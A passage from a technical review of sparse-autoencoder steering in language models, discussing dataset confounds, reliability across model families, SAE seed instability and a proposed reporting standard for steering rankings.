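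The agreement on countries is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would give, because all three models use the same dataset. The two kinds of country question and the one about capitals make up about 41% of the known facts in Gemma and Mistral but only 6% to 7% of the unknown ones, and Llama has a similar imbalance. If this imbalance caused the gains on country questions in Llama, it would cause them in Gemma and Mistral too. Repeating the experiment in one model, with the same mix of question types in every training set, would therefore be more informative than adding a fourth model.

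Other work suggests that changing the questions can matter as much as changing the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering's reliability depends heavily on the dataset and the behaviour, and that steering often works less well when the prompts change.

### Steering across many model families

Most studies of SAE steering cover four models or fewer, partly because each model needs its own SAE. Results may not hold even across these few. For example, the link between neighbour density and steering cost only partly held in Qwen3 8B.

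Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran a much broader test of three methods that don't use SAEs. They covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector:

- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The experimenter adds it to the residual stream.
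- A task vector is a residual-stream vector that the experimenter records while the model reads five worked examples. It replaces the vector at the same layer on a new prompt.

The eleven tasks included antonyms, translation and the capitals of countries. For each combination of model and task, the researchers compared accuracy under steering with accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table gives the share of combinations in which steering recovered more than a given part of that accuracy:

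| Method | More than 50% | More than 75% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% |

The default settings caused much of the failure. Earlier work on GPT-J had found that about ten heads were enough for a function vector. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. This is a good reason to tune every latent separately in every model, as *MoRFI* does.

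The tuned figures are optimistic, though. Da Silva and colleagues tried 64 combinations of strength and number of heads at every layer, or about 2,000 settings in a model with 32 layers. They reported the best result on the same 50 word pairs they used for the search, so some of the improvement is probably due to chance. They chose this generous measure to show that the method often fails even under it.

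Their third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more truthful by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. Its inventors had tested it only on the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Accuracy stayed at 32% for both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, and fell from 39% to 37% for Qwen 2 7B.

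Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural reason for these differences and mostly found none. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to imitate a larger model and works very differently internally: its early layers can assign a probability of nearly 1 to a single token. Gemma 2 9B also had the smallest gains in *MoRFI*, but the SAE and training settings were different too, so this could be a coincidence.

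Success in three models is encouraging but limited evidence. If a method works in a share *q* of all models, the chance that it works in three chosen at random is *q*³. This is 5% when *q* is 0.37, so three successes can't rule out that the method fails in most models. Showing with 95% confidence that a method works in at least 90% of models would take 29 successes without a failure. The models in *MoRFI* were also not a random sample, since the researchers needed open models of manageable size with public SAEs.

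### SAEs retrained with another seed

A result can also depend on which SAE the experimenter uses. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed can lead to different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

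Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and took one as the reference. A reference latent reappears in another SAE if some decoder direction there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Its reappearance rate over the other 95 SAEs is

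$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\,d_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\right]$$

The average rate was about 0.75, which isn't directly comparable with the 30% because the models and SAE sizes differ. Many latents reappeared in almost every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing a group of stable latents from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing a group of unstable ones four times as large.

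Yet the space that the unstable latents span was much the same from one seed to the next. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one SAE covers a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another covers it with

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and can reconstruct any vector in the space. But no vector in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so none of the latents count as reappearing.

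The choice of SAE could change a ranking by steering effect. If the useful direction is (1, 0, 0), the first SAE has a latent that points exactly along it. For a push of the same length, the best latents in the second SAE move the model only two-thirds as far in that direction, and they also push it sideways. Increasing the coefficient by half makes up the distance but also increases the sideways push. An experimenter using the second SAE on the same model might find a smaller gain at a higher coefficient, or no useful latent.

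*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs with similar functional behaviour don't necessarily have reproducible features. So a good reconstruction score isn't enough to show that latent 21682 would reappear. Bolik and colleagues describe the Llama SAEs as TopK-style, the type that Paulo and Belrose found less consistent.

Researchers could check the leading latents in *MoRFI* without training new SAEs, because other public SAEs exist for each model it studies. Llama Scope includes a version with about 131,000 latents. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* announces SAEs for every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 9B, and Kissane and colleagues released one for Mistral 7B at the same position as *MoRFI*'s.

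The quickest check is to find the direction in the new SAE that is closest to each leading latent. In Llama, the best of 131,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07, so a cosine of 0.7 would be a clear match. The experimenter could then steer with the matching latent. A fuller check would repeat the whole search with the new SAE and look for gains of similar size on the same kinds of question. Because these SAEs also differ in size or design, a match would be stronger evidence than one between two seeds of the same design. A failure to match would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

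### A reporting standard

A ranking that others can compare across models would include the following:

- **Set-up.** Give the exact versions of the model and of the model that the SAE came from, the layer, the number of latents, and the reconstruction error on both the original and the fine-tuned model.
- **Search budget.** Steer the same number of candidates in each model, with the same number of coefficients. Where one shortlist is longer, draw random subsets of equal size and report the average best gain. Saved results from the full search are enough for this.
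- **Gains.** Report accuracy before and after steering, the change in percentage points, the relative gain and, where there is a natural target, the share of the gap closed.
- **Strength.** Give each push as a coefficient, as a length and relative to the shift from fine-tuning, along with the damage that ordinary latents do at the same coefficient.
- **Both signs.** For every latent in the ranking, publish the effects of adding and subtracting it at each coefficient, including those that lower accuracy.
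- **Matched controls.** Run the same search on equally active latents from outside the shortlist, and test random directions at the same lengths.
- **Test questions.** Fix the latents and coefficients in development, run each once on the test questions, and report every latent separately as well as the average.
- **A second SAE.** Repeat the search with another SAE for the same model, and report the closest match to each leading latent and the gain from steering with it.

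*MoRFI* already meets part of this standard. It reports accuracies, relative gains, push lengths and test results for its leading latents, and it tunes every finalist over the same 15 coefficients. The matched search and the second SAE would need the most new computing. For Llama, each would take up to 3,242 evaluations on the development questions if it used shortlists of the same length, so adding both would triple the computing needed for the search. Screening on a sample of questions first, as described earlier, would reduce this considerably.
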